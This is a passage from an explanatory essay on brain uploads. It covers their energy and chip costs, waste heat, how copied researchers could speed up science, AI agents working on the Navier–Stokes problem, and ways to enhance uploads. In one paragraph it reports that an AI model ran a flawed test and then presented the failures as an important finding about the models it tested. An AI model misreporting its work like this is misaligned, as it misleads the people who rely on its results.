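Both trends measure arithmetic, but the number of chips an upload needs depends mainly on memory. NVIDIA says its newest chip, Rubin, has up to 288 gigabytes of fast memory, and the chip reportedly draws 2,300 watts (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*). About 5,600 Rubins would have as much memory as 20,000 H100s. At full power they would draw 12.8 megawatts, only 9 percent less than the H100s, which came out four years earlier. NVIDIA claims that Rubin does up to ten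 times as much work per unit of energy as its predecessor, but that figure is for AI agents, which rely heavily on matrix circuits that brain models can't use.

Brains use so little energy partly because each synapse stores its own strength. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, cites an estimate that passing one signal across a synapse takes about 10⁻¹⁴ joules. A GPU simulating that signal first has to fetch the synapse's data from memory. Ho and colleagues put reading memory at 5 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit, so the fetch alone takes roughly 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules, or 300,000 times as much as the signal in the brain. For a whole upload, reading memory alone would use 400 to 600 kilowatts.

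Neuromorphic chips avoid much of this by keeping memory next to the circuits that use it. Intel says its Hala Point system draws at most 2,600 watts. Holding 170 trillion synapses would take about 1,300 of these systems, which would draw about 3.5 megawatts in total. That is a quarter of what the H100s need, but the simulated neurons would be much simpler.

For the climate, the source of the electricity matters more than the amount, at least at first. On a grid that emits 450 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, roughly the world average, one upload drawing 14 megawatts would cause 55,000 tons of emissions a year, as much as about 12,000 average people. On nuclear or solar power, it would cause very little. Early uploads would be too few to make much difference. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of all AI data centers in late 2025 at about 30 gigawatts, which is 0.15 percent of world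 energy use and enough for around 860 uploads. If uploads took over chips that would otherwise run AI systems, they would add almost nothing to world energy use.

Uploads could match living people on land use more easily than on energy use. A solar farm produces roughly 10 watts per square meter on average, so an upload drawing 14 megawatts would need 140 hectares of panels, more than 200 times the farmland that feeds a person. An upload drawing less than 60 kilowatts would need less land for its panels than a person needs for food. Cutting the power from 14 megawatts to that level would take about eight doublings in efficiency, or 16 years at the faster pace.

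### How efficient chips can become

These trends can't continue forever. Ho and colleagues used the energy needed to switch transistors and charge the wires between them to estimate how efficient conventional chips can become. Their central estimate, which has a wide margin of error, is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. Dividing 14 megawatts by 207 gives 68 kilowatts, still 28 times an average person's energy use.

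A machine designed for brain models might use less power, because an upload would leave most of the H100's arithmetic capacity unused. The 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second that djbinder estimated would take 1 to 3.5 kilowatts at Ho and colleagues' limit. But their calculation covers the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out the energy needed to move data to and from separate memory chips. Engineers would also have to cut the energy for reading memory by a factor of more than 200 to bring an upload down to a person's 2.4 kilowatts.

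The limit matters for wages too. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, Ho and colleagues' figure for American industry, drawing 14 megawatts costs $1,400 an hour, seven times what a senior professional earns. Even if hardware were free, an upload that drew 68 kilowatts would cost about $60,000 a year to run. The uploads living on $900 a year in the example of 10 trillion could afford only about 1 kilowatt each, so conventional chips may never support them at that price.

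### Landauer's limit and reversible computing

The limit for conventional chips comes from the way engineers build them. Physics sets a much lower one. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains it with an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. When the output is 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the gate has lost the information about which it was. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

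k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Landauer's limit would allow uploads to run on little power. If an upload performed 10¹⁸ operations a second and each one erased a thousand bits, the minimum would be about 3 watts. Sandberg cites a simple model in which each spike in the brain loses about one bit, which puts the minimum for a whole brain below a billionth of a watt, though he calls this a very weak bound. Real transistors need 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum just to store a bit reliably, according to Ho and colleagues. Refrigerating the chips doesn't help on Earth, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the lower temperature saves.

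A computer can in principle go below Landauer's limit by not erasing anything. Such a computer, called a reversible computer, keeps enough information to run every step backwards. It also changes its voltages gradually and returns most of the energy to the power supply, whereas an ordinary chip turns that energy into heat each time a wire discharges.

The disadvantage of reversible chips is speed. *Hannah Earley*, a blog post about a researcher in the field, explains that a reversible chip gives off less heat the more slowly it runs. If heat per operation is proportional to speed, a chip at half speed releases half as much heat per operation and does half as many operations per second, so it needs a quarter of the power. Two such chips do the same work as one full-speed chip and use half the power.

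At present that would cost far more than it saved. One upload's chips cost about $600 million, and five years of electricity at 14 megawatts costs about $61 million. Buying twice as many chips would cost another $600 million and save $31 million. Reversible computing would become attractive once chips were cheap compared with electricity, and mostly for uploads that didn't need to think quickly. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* notes that ideas from reversible computing already save some energy in ordinary chips, but fully reversible processors are still experimental. Ho and colleagues left these processors out of their estimate because using them would require a substantial redesign.

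### Tiny bodies and hot cities

Hanson assumed in 1994 that the energy problem would be solved. He imagined brains made of the nanomechanical computers that the engineer Eric Drexler had designed on paper, which would calculate with moving parts a few atoms across. An upload with such a brain could have a human-shaped body 7 millimeters tall, think and move 260 times as fast as a person, and use 16 watts. The body would be that small so that it could keep up with the brain, because a limb 260 times shorter can swing about 260 times as fast.

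This upload would use about 1/325 as much energy per hour of experience as a human brain. Hanson assumed it would need only 10¹⁵ instructions a second to run at human speed, several hundred times fewer than djbinder's estimate. Nobody has built the kind of computer Hanson had in mind.

Even so, heat would be a problem. A body 260 times shorter than a person has about 68,000 times less surface area, so 16 watts would come to roughly 600 kilowatts per square meter of skin. The skin would have to be at about 1,500 °C to radiate that much, which is hot enough to glow. Hanson wrote that such uploads would glow like Tinkerbell, or might live underwater to keep cool. He thought billions of them could live in one high-rise with enough power and cooling. Two billion would need 32 gigawatts, slightly more than all the AI data centers of late 2025.

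In *The Age of Em*, Hanson puts most uploads in a few tall, hot, dense cities, where pipes for cooling and transport take up about as much space as the computers. Cold water flows in, and hot air rises into clouds overhead. Fast uploads have a strong reason to live close together because communication delays feel longer to them. A radio signal takes 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, which would feel like 11 minutes to an upload running 260 times as fast as a person. Hanson expects space to seem more forbidding to fast uploads for the same reason, which makes Ulrich's asteroid mines and Strout's emigration less likely.

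A city of a million uploads, each drawing 68 kilowatts, would release 68 gigawatts of heat. The city could be small, but if its cooling water warmed by 10 °C, it would need about 1,600 cubic meters per second, a flow on the scale of the Rhine. A river with that flow would be 10 °C warmer downstream if the city used all of it for cooling.

### Why efficiency may not reduce energy use

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find more uses for cheaper power. Economists call this a rebound, and AI already shows a strong one. Chips become about 40 percent more efficient each year, but Epoch AI finds that demand for computing has grown faster. The record for the most powerful AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

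Uploads would probably have an even stronger rebound, because when they become cheaper to run, they can be copied until wages fall to the new running cost. If a new chip halved the energy an upload needs and employers responded by running three times as many uploads, total energy use would rise by half. Limits on copying could prevent this increase.

If 10 trillion uploads each used 2.4 kilowatts, as a person does, they would use 24,000 terawatts, 1,200 times what the world uses now. Even if each needed only 20 watts, like a brain, they would use 200 terawatts.

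### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. This heat hardly matters to the climate today, but it would if energy use doubled every 18 months, as output does in Hanson's growth model.

Sunlight reaches the Earth at 1,361 watts per square meter over a disk of 1.275 × 10¹⁴ square meters, for a total of about 174,000 terawatts. The Earth reflects roughly 30 percent and absorbs the other 122,000 terawatts, and 1 percent of that is 1,220 terawatts. Growing from 20 to 1,220 terawatts is a 61-fold increase, or 5.9 doublings, which would take 8.9 years at 18 months per doubling.

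Spread over the Earth's surface, 1,220 terawatts is 2.4 watts per square meter. Everything people have done to the atmosphere since 1750 has a net warming effect of about 3 watts per square meter, so waste heat would add almost as much again, even if none of the energy came from fossil fuels. The table includes the slower growth expected if computer prices halved every three or four years.

| Waste heat compared with absorbed sunlight | Energy use | Years, if energy use doubles every 18 months | Every 26 months | Every 34 months |
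| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 122 TW | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1% | 1,220 TW | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| 10% | 12,200 TW | 14 | 20 | 26 |
| 100% | 122,000 TW | 19 | 27 | 36 |

The weakest assumption is that energy use rises in step with output. In rich countries, it has grown much more slowly than output. If the whole economy became 207 times as efficient, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate for chips, output could grow about 12,600-fold before waste heat reached 1 percent of absorbed sunlight. That would take 13.6 doublings, or about 20 years. The efficiency gain would delay reaching that level by only 11 years, because output would be growing so fast.

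The calculation also doesn't apply to solar panels on the ground, which mostly collect sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. But at 10 watts per square meter, producing 1,220 terawatts would take 122 million square kilometers, about four-fifths of all the land on Earth. To avoid both using that much land and warming the climate, an economy this large would have to move much of its computing into space. More likely, the cost of power and cooling would slow growth well before the economy reached this size.

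### What would protect nature

Hanson has remarked that an economy of uploads wouldn't need ecosystems. People protect forests, rivers and insects partly because they depend on them for food and clean water. Uploads would still need cooling water and some protection from floods, but they could get both without a living ecosystem. They would also tolerate heat that people couldn't. Warming of 10 °C would ruin many harvests, but chips already work at close to 100 °C, and Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, would rise by only 3 percent.

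Biological humans would still need a livable planet, and they could pay to protect it if they owned much of the economy. Scientific American's article on uploaded brains casts doubt on whether they would stay rich, because much cleverer uploads should find a way to take their income. In that case, nature's main defenders would lose the money to protect it at about the same time as their own security.

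Uploads might also protect nature because they love it. The first ones would have the values of the people whose brains were scanned, and many people care about places they will never visit. Competition could weaken this motive, since an upload that gave money to a forest would have less to spend on copies than one that didn't. Virtual forests might weaken it too, by satisfying uploads who missed real ones. Strout called the matter an ethical issue, which is probably right, because an upload that cared only about its own survival would have little reason to save a rain forest.

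Protecting land might be cheap at first. If uploads crowded into a few cities, most of the world's forests would have little commercial value to them, and governments could set aside large reserves before anyone wanted the land for solar power. Waste heat is harder to deal with because it spreads everywhere, including into reserves. Limiting it would take a worldwide cap or tax, which would also raise the cost of running every upload. As with limits on copying, governments would find it much easier to impose one while there were few uploads than after billions of them depended on cheap power.

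## How far uploads could speed up science

Hanson's growth model assumes that general technology improves by 1 percent a year, as if uploads did every job except research. But uploads could do research too. If they did it much faster than people, chips might get cheaper sooner and medicine might make decades of progress in a few years. The speedup depends on how many researchers can usefully work on a problem, how differently they think, and how long they must wait for experiments.

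### How copying could add research effort

The simplest gain would come from copying very good researchers. A field that depends on a handful of exceptional people, such as the search for a vaccine against one parasite, could have hundreds of them. How much this would help depends on why those people stand out, because copying a researcher's brain would reproduce her ability but not her resources. Someone who publishes five times as much as her colleagues may have far more ability, or she may have the largest grant, the best students and priority access to the microscope.

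Copying would also spread the cost of training. A scientist usually finishes her doctorate in her late twenties, and if she changes fields later she spends years catching up. One upload could spend two years learning a new field, and a hundred copies of it would then know that field. If running an upload costs an estimated $350 million a year, the training would cost $7 million per copy, or 2% of the cost of running that copy for a year.

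Running uploads faster would help most with work that has to be done in order. If a mathematician needs the result of one step before she can start the next, two people can't work on them at the same time. An upload of her running at five times human speed, which is probably the most that current chips could manage, would finish both steps sooner, without having to brief colleagues or duplicate work.

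Employers could also avoid fatigue by starting each task with a rested and briefed copy, as with the uploaded engineer described earlier. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) suggests saving an upload regularly and making copies from the state in which it worked best. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Suppose a scientist has three excellent hours a day. An upload of that scientist living through an ordinary day would also have three, but the same chips could provide 24 by running only fresh copies.

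Almost all important research takes more than an hour, though. When a copy ends, any half-formed idea it hasn't written down is lost, and the next copy has to read what the others wrote. That reading might take 15 minutes of each hour, and longer as the notes accumulate. The method probably suits checking calculations and writing code better than working on a problem that takes months of thought.

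Starting several copies of a researcher at a difficult decision looks more useful. Suppose a chemist has read everything about a molecule and sees six plausible ways to make it. Today she picks one and may spend a year on it before she tries the second. Six copies of her could each try a different one. Six colleagues could too, but she would first have to explain the problem to them, and much of what she knows would be hard to put into words.

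### What more researchers would achieve

Economists describe the link between research effort and progress with a research production function. A common form is

growth of knowledge = c × S^λ × A^(−d)

The growth of knowledge is the percentage by which it increases each year. S is research effort, usually the number of researchers adjusted for quality. A is the knowledge people already have, which economists measure by its results, such as how many transistors fit on a chip. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to adding researchers. If λ is 1, a hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast. If they get in each other's way and repeat each other's work, λ is lower, and at 0.5 progress is only ten times as fast. The exponent d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, and c is a constant that sets the scale.

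*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with progress in a range of industries, products and firms. In almost all of them, effort had risen steeply while each researcher achieved less. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

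That figure is enough to estimate d for chips. If the number of transistors doubled every two years for 42 years, it doubled 21 times, and each doubling took about 15 percent more researchers than the one before. With λ at 1, this gives a d of 0.2. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate a d of about 3.1, so whenever technology improves by 1 percent, the country needs about 3.1 percent more researchers to keep the growth rate from falling.

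Later work mostly supports them. A follow-up study, mentioned on the science and technology blog Nintil, applied the same method to China and Germany and also found a decline. Clancy reviews evidence from other papers in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* and largely agrees.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the usual reading of these figures. Growth also depends on what companies do with ideas. If companies had become slower to adopt good ones, research would look less productive even if ideas were as easy to find as ever. Uploaded scientists would then produce plenty of ideas, but those ideas would take a long time to reach anyone. This objection matters for the estimate of 3.1, which rests on economic growth, but much less for chips, because transistor counts measure the technical result directly.

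Suppose uploads multiplied the number of chip researchers by 100, and the number then stayed constant. The table shows how long the next doubling and the next ten doublings would take under the formula. Ten doublings would normally take 20 years. The value of d falls along with λ because both have to fit the same 18-fold rise in researchers.

| λ | d | Next doubling | Next ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
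| 1 | 0.2 | 8 days | 5 months |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 24 days | 13 months |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11 weeks | 35 months |

Progress slows as the easier ideas run out. In the first row, the tenth doubling takes 27 days, and after about 33 doublings the enlarged workforce could only match the old pace of one doubling every two years. An increase in the number of researchers therefore speeds up progress only temporarily, unless the number keeps rising.

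The eight-day figure is not credible because the formula leaves out the time spent waiting for physical processes. A batch of advanced chips, for example, spends roughly three months in the factory, and its designers have to test it before they know what to change.

The hardware of 2026 also could not run enough uploads to make all of science a hundred times larger. All the world's AI chips together could run only 1,000 to 4,000 uploads, and there are millions of human researchers. But 2,000 uploads would make a specialty of 20 people a hundred times larger, and the 10 to 40 uploads that could run on 1 percent of the chips would make it 1.5 to 3 times as large. Uploads would probably affect science first in small fields where a few people hold most of the expertise.

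### What copies lose by thinking alike

Nobody has measured λ for uploads, but it would probably be lower than for separate people, because copies of one person are likely to have the same ideas.

Suppose a mathematician, Clara, has the right way of thinking for 30 percent of the open problems in her field. Each attempt she makes at one of these has a 10 percent chance of success, and she would never solve the other 70 percent. Her chance of solving a randomly chosen problem in one attempt is therefore 3 percent. The table compares copies of Clara with other mathematicians who are equally good but whose blind spots are independent of hers. Everyone makes one attempt at the same problem.

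| Team | Chance of solving the problem |
| --- | --- |
| Clara alone | 3% |
| 10 copies of Clara | 20% |
| 10 different people | 26% |
| 100 copies of Clara | 30% |
| 100 different people | 95% |
| 20 different people with 5 copies of each | 93% |

The first ten copies of Clara are nearly as useful as ten different people. After that, the copies soon reach the limit of what Clara can do, and even a million of them would solve no more than 30 percent of problems. But a laboratory could avoid this without scanning many brains, since five copies each of 20 people do almost as well as 100 different people.

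Real mathematicians share teachers and textbooks, so their blind spots overlap and the figures for different people are too high. The figures for copies may be too low, because copies diverge with experience. For example, a research director could give each copy of Clara different papers to read for a year before they all tried the problem.

Shared blind spots would be a more serious problem when copies check each other's work. If an uploaded mathematician overlooks a hidden assumption in a proof, a fresh copy of her may well overlook it too. Mathematicians can catch such gaps with a proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies every logical step of a proof written in its language. Biologists have nothing similar for checking claims about cells, so uploaded biologists would need referees who weren't copies of themselves.

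### Waiting for experiments

Suppose a project takes ten months, and the researchers spend three of them waiting for something physical to happen. If they think five times as fast, the other seven months shrink to 1.4, and the project takes 4.4 months, which is 2.3 times as fast. If they think 1,000 times as fast, the seven months shrink to about five hours, but the three months of waiting remain, so the project is only 3.3 times as fast. Thinking even faster would make almost no difference.

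Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If w is the share of the time spent waiting and s is the speed-up of thought, the project goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

| Share of the project spent waiting | Thought 5 times as fast | Thought 1,000 times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 5 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

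Pure mathematics belongs near the top of this table, and much of biology near the bottom. If 60 percent of a project is waiting, researchers at five times human speed already get most of the benefit that any speed could give. The limits of current chips therefore hardly matter for such projects, though they matter a great deal in mathematics.

Biologists who want to know how neurons change as a brain learns can grow neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, preserve them chemically and examine them under a microscope. The neurons take one to three months to mature, and preserving them kills them, so each one shows its state at only one moment. If one round takes nine weeks of growing, one week of laboratory work and two weeks of analysis and planning, human researchers could do 4.3 rounds a year. If uploads sped up only the analysis and planning, they could do 5 rounds a year at five times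 human speed and 5.2 at 1,000 times.

A well-run laboratory could avoid some of the waiting by starting a new batch of neurons every week, so that mature cells were always ready. The nine weeks would then matter only when an experiment needed cells nobody had thought to grow, such as neurons with a particular mutation. The laboratory could also run many experiments at once. A microscope that takes half an hour per measurement can make about 17,000 a year, so 60 microscopes could make a million. A large team of copies could plan all these measurements and study the results, which a small human team might not have time to do.

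Choosing better experiments would help even more. If a project needs eight rounds of 12 weeks each, instant thought would save 16 weeks, while planning that cut the number of rounds to four would save 48. This is a reason to value the quality of uploaded scientists, and the variety of their ideas, above their speed.

Simulating the chemistry on a computer would remove the need to grow cells, but with present methods each simulated measurement would, by a rough estimate, cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. Some waits can't be shortened by any method. For example, doctors can't learn whether a treatment still works after five years until five years have passed.

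### Ten thousand AI mathematicians

The closest thing to a test of copied researchers comes from designed AI, which is built or trained without copying a particular brain. In September 2026, OpenAI had many copies of one AI model work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The copies proved that this can happen when a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest.

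OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how they did it. Staff divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, search a stored copy of the internet and run programs. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it doesn't. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later it used its Codex software to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

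If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for one person working full-time. So in a field without laboratory experiments, people can use copies to do a huge amount of work and get a result within days. Uploaded mathematicians would have the same advantage.

The agents don't seem to have spent much time coordinating. They wrote about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments these models produce) and sent 2.7 million messages, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens (36,000 words) they wrote. Copies of a human mathematician might also work mostly alone, though they would read each other's notes much more slowly than AIs do.

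The agents all ran on the same model, apart from an update partway through, yet they didn't all get stuck in the same place. The instructions to try different approaches, and the later pooling of ideas, may have prevented this. OpenAI didn't run a comparison group without them, so nobody can tell how much they helped. A research director could give copies of Clara the same instructions, but the AI had trained on a vast range of mathematics, and Clara's copies would know only what she had learned.

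We can infer very little about λ from this result. The 10,000 agents did up to 176 times as much work as the 100 that solved the Euler problem, but their problem was harder, and they had a hint from the Euler solution and, by the end, a better model. A thousand agents might have finished in the same 88 hours, or they might have needed ten times as long, about 33 days longer.

People also did an important part of the work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says the agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, who picked the problems and decided when to concentrate on this one. The effort began after the mathematicians heard a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which gave them reason to think a solution was within reach. The rumor was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University,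 and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the two had worked on the problem for almost a year, with a lot of help from AI, before a breakthrough in August. OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw this work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. The 88 hours therefore measure only how long the agents took after people had chosen a promising target, and choosing one is usually a slow part of research.

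The cost was modest. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would have cost about $6.5 million. At $40,000 an hour, that would run one upload at human speed for about 160 hours, or four working weeks.

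### Research that needs judgment

Most research problems, unlike famous open problems, have no exact statement and no answer that a computer can check. Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing charts, and graded the work by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a person had submitted it.

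The models were good at suggesting research directions but much weaker at turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. If a laboratory ran 10,000 copies of such a researcher, they could all make the same mistake and report it confidently.

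In November, Hong tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) and found that all of them still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

These failures are a poor guide to how well a single upload would do. A faithful upload of an Epoch researcher would meet the standard on its first day, because it would have the researcher's judgment about which results matter and which come from a badly designed test. People take years to acquire that judgment, and it is probably the most valuable thing a copy of a scientist would bring to a laboratory.

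The findings are more relevant to large teams of copies. A human researcher who gets stuck can ask a colleague with a different background, but a thousand copies started from the same saved state would tend to have the same first idea, and might well prefer it to an outsider's better one. Their employer would have to push them toward a second and third idea, as OpenAI did with its agents, and would need someone who isn't one of the copies to judge which idea was best.

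## Ways to make an upload more capable than a human

A faithful upload of a good scientist has only that scientist's abilities. Making it more capable could mean three things, which Nick Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary written for an online reading group, explains his terms. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds that divide up the work. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice can't, much as people can do things that no other animal can. The summary compares the three to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

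An upload running on fast enough hardware is the simplest example of a speed superintelligence. According to *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), at 10,000 times human speed it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Today's chips could probably run an upload at five times human speed at most. At 10,000 times, each step of the simulation would have to finish in ten nanoseconds. Light travels three meters in that time, so all the hardware would have to fit in a small room.

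Running an upload faster or copying it doesn't change how much one mind can grasp at once. If a student loses the thread of a proof because she can't keep six conditions in her head, she would still lose it at 10,000 times human speed. She could make up for some of this by taking notes and going over the proof for what felt to her like years, but she would need a better mind to see at a glance why it works. Bostrom thinks each kind of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so in the long run they could all do the same things.

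### How far human ability already varies

Human brains share roughly the same design but differ greatly in ability. Psychologists measure these differences in standard deviations. One standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ test, and about two-thirds of people are within that distance of the average. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives the odds of being six standard deviations above average as one in a billion, so about eight people alive today should be at that level. It gives the odds of seven as one in a trillion. Only about 110 billion people have ever lived, so probably no one has ever been seven above.

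Test designers fit IQ scores to a bell curve, so these numbers measure how rare a person is rather than what that person can do. A score of 205, for example, would mean that someone was one in a trillion. Still, nothing suggests that the most capable person so far came close to the limits of the human brain.

A change that helps an average person may do nothing for an upload, because employers would choose very capable people to scan. Someone who already sleeps well, concentrates for hours and loves the work has less to gain from a cure for distraction.

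### Selecting and training copies

The safest technique is to start all work from the saved state in which an upload performed best. This changes nothing in the brain, but the result is never better than the person's best hour, and a state that is excellent for proofs may be poor for interviews. The saved state also goes out of date, so an engineer saved last March has to read about everything that has happened since then every time she starts.

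Shulman proposes teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, testing them all, and using the best as the starting point for the next round. Suppose an uploaded analyst forecasts company profits. Like most people, she tends to judge how much a company will grow by how fast it has grown so far, because that is an easier question. Her employer could try a thousand ways of training her out of this habit and test each copy on old cases whose outcomes she has never seen.

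Suppose that after a month of varied training, the copies' true abilities have a standard deviation of 3 points, on a scale where the standard deviation for people in general is 15. The table shows how far above the average copy the best one would be. The third column assumes that luck affects the test scores as much as ability does, so the highest score is partly due to luck. The cost assumes $40,000 an hour for each upload.

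| Copies trained | Gain with a perfect test | Gain with a noisy test | Cost of a month's training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.6 points | 3.3 points | $290 million |
| 100 | 7.5 points | 5.3 points | $2.9 billion |
| 1,000 | 9.7 points | 6.9 points | $29 billion |
| 1 million | 14.6 points | 10.3 points | $29 trillion |

Going from a thousand copies to a million costs a thousand times as much but increases the gain by only half. Several small rounds, each starting from the previous round's winner, would be a better use of the money, provided the gains added up. Retesting the top few copies on new cases would also cheaply remove much of the luck from the selection.

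The copies can still learn the wrong thing. If the old cases all come from a period of steady growth, the winner may be the most optimistic copy. This is more likely with a thousand copies than with ten, because there are more chances for one to hit on something that works only on the test.

Copies have a great advantage as experimental subjects because they start out identical. To detect a difference between two groups reliably, researchers need about 16 ÷ d² subjects in each, where d is the size of the effect divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Finding a 3-point improvement among ordinary people, with a standard deviation of 15, takes about 400 people per group. If the scores of identical copies varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 5, about 45 copies per group would be enough. However, such an experiment tests a method on only one person. Shulman expects that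 some methods would work only on the upload they were developed with, while others would also help unrelated uploads.

### Drugs, surgery and genes in software

Shulman also suggests altering the brain model to imitate drugs, brain surgery and genetic changes. To imitate a drug, programmers would change the numbers for whatever the drug acts on. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, slows the removal of dopamine from synapses, so the program would make dopamine linger there. Programmers could limit the change to one part of the brain, which no pill can do, and reverse it instantly.

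Simulating a drug that acts on dopamine requires a model that includes dopamine. Both reference cases in the 2025 report on brain emulation leave out such chemicals, so an upload built to either standard would have nothing for the simulated drug to change.

Existing drugs do little to improve cognition in healthy adults. Stimulants such as methylphenidate and modafinil raise scores on cognitive tests by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations on average, or about two or three IQ points. More precise versions might do better, but no known drug makes an ordinary person brilliant.

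Changing someone's character is much easier than making them more capable. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and that changing one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects cognitive style. By contrast, patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. An upload whose learning rules were slightly wrong might therefore resemble someone on long-term medication, recognizably the same person but with different moods and habits of learning. Anyone testing an edit would have to check for such changes as well as for higher scores.

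A gene's effects are harder to imitate than a drug's. A gene variant that raises intelligence may do so by changing how the brain grows before birth and in childhood, and an adult upload is past that stage. Programmers could copy the variant's effects on an adult brain, but those might be the least important ones.

Motivation may be a more promising target. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, notes that an upload that never got bored or tired would have a clear advantage over people. But boredom also makes a chemist give up on a reaction that has failed forty times. Losing that useful impatience might not be the worst risk for an upload that could edit its own motives. Sotala imagines one that is upset about its friends dying and gives itself the delusion that they will always be alive, after which it might not want to be cured. The obvious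 safeguard is to have an unedited copy compare itself with the edited upload and decide whether to restore the original.

### Bigger brains

Surgeons can't add much to a living brain, because the skull has little spare room. *Prosthetic connectivity* (2022) proposes using implanted electrodes to connect distant parts of one brain. In an upload, a new connection or neuron is just another entry in a database.

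Sotala suggests that extra hardware could give an upload something like a larger working memory, which would let it follow more trains of thought and weigh more considerations when making a decision. As evidence, he cites studies that found a correlation between brain size and intelligence in rats, in humans and across species.

The correlation between brain size and IQ in humans is weak, at roughly 0.2 to 0.4. If it is 0.3, people whose brains are one standard deviation (about 10 percent) larger than average would score 4 or 5 IQ points higher on average. Adding 10 percent more neurons to a fully developed brain might not raise its score, because people with large brains have had them since childhood and have spent their lives learning with them. Elephants have brains about three times the size of ours, so the arrangement of the neurons clearly matters too.

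New neurons with random connections would only add noise until learning adjusted those connections to fit the upload's established circuits, perhaps over years. Engineers could start with a small patch, check that the upload kept its old skills, and monitor whether the new neurons began to contribute to any task. They would also have to watch for seizures, since extra connections that excite other neurons can set off runaway firing.

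The hardware would be expensive too. Nearly all the synapses in the usual estimate of 170 trillion are in the neocortex. An upload with ten times as many cortical neurons, each with the usual number of synapses, would need about 200,000 H100s and cost $400,000 an hour.

### Links to software and to other minds

An upload could use a calculator or a search engine through a virtual screen, as people do. A direct link to these tools would save the time it takes to read and type. It would improve the upload's understanding only if it supplied a new way of perceiving something.

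Sotala describes one such idea, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "codic cortex" for programmers. The visual cortex makes a blue cup look blue under both yellow and red light. A codic cortex would similarly make two very different programs look the same if they compute the same sequence of numbers. Researchers could easily test it by timing how long the upload takes to find planted bugs. Designing it would be hard, because someone would have to work out which features of a program it should pick up and how to present them to a brain that evolved to recognize fruit and faces.

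Uploads might also join their minds together, which Sotala and the AI researcher Harri Valpola called "mind coalescence" in a separate 2012 paper. Merging two minds would be like reversing an operation that surgeons sometimes use to treat severe epilepsy. They cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million fibers that connects the two halves of the brain, and each half can then act partly on its own.

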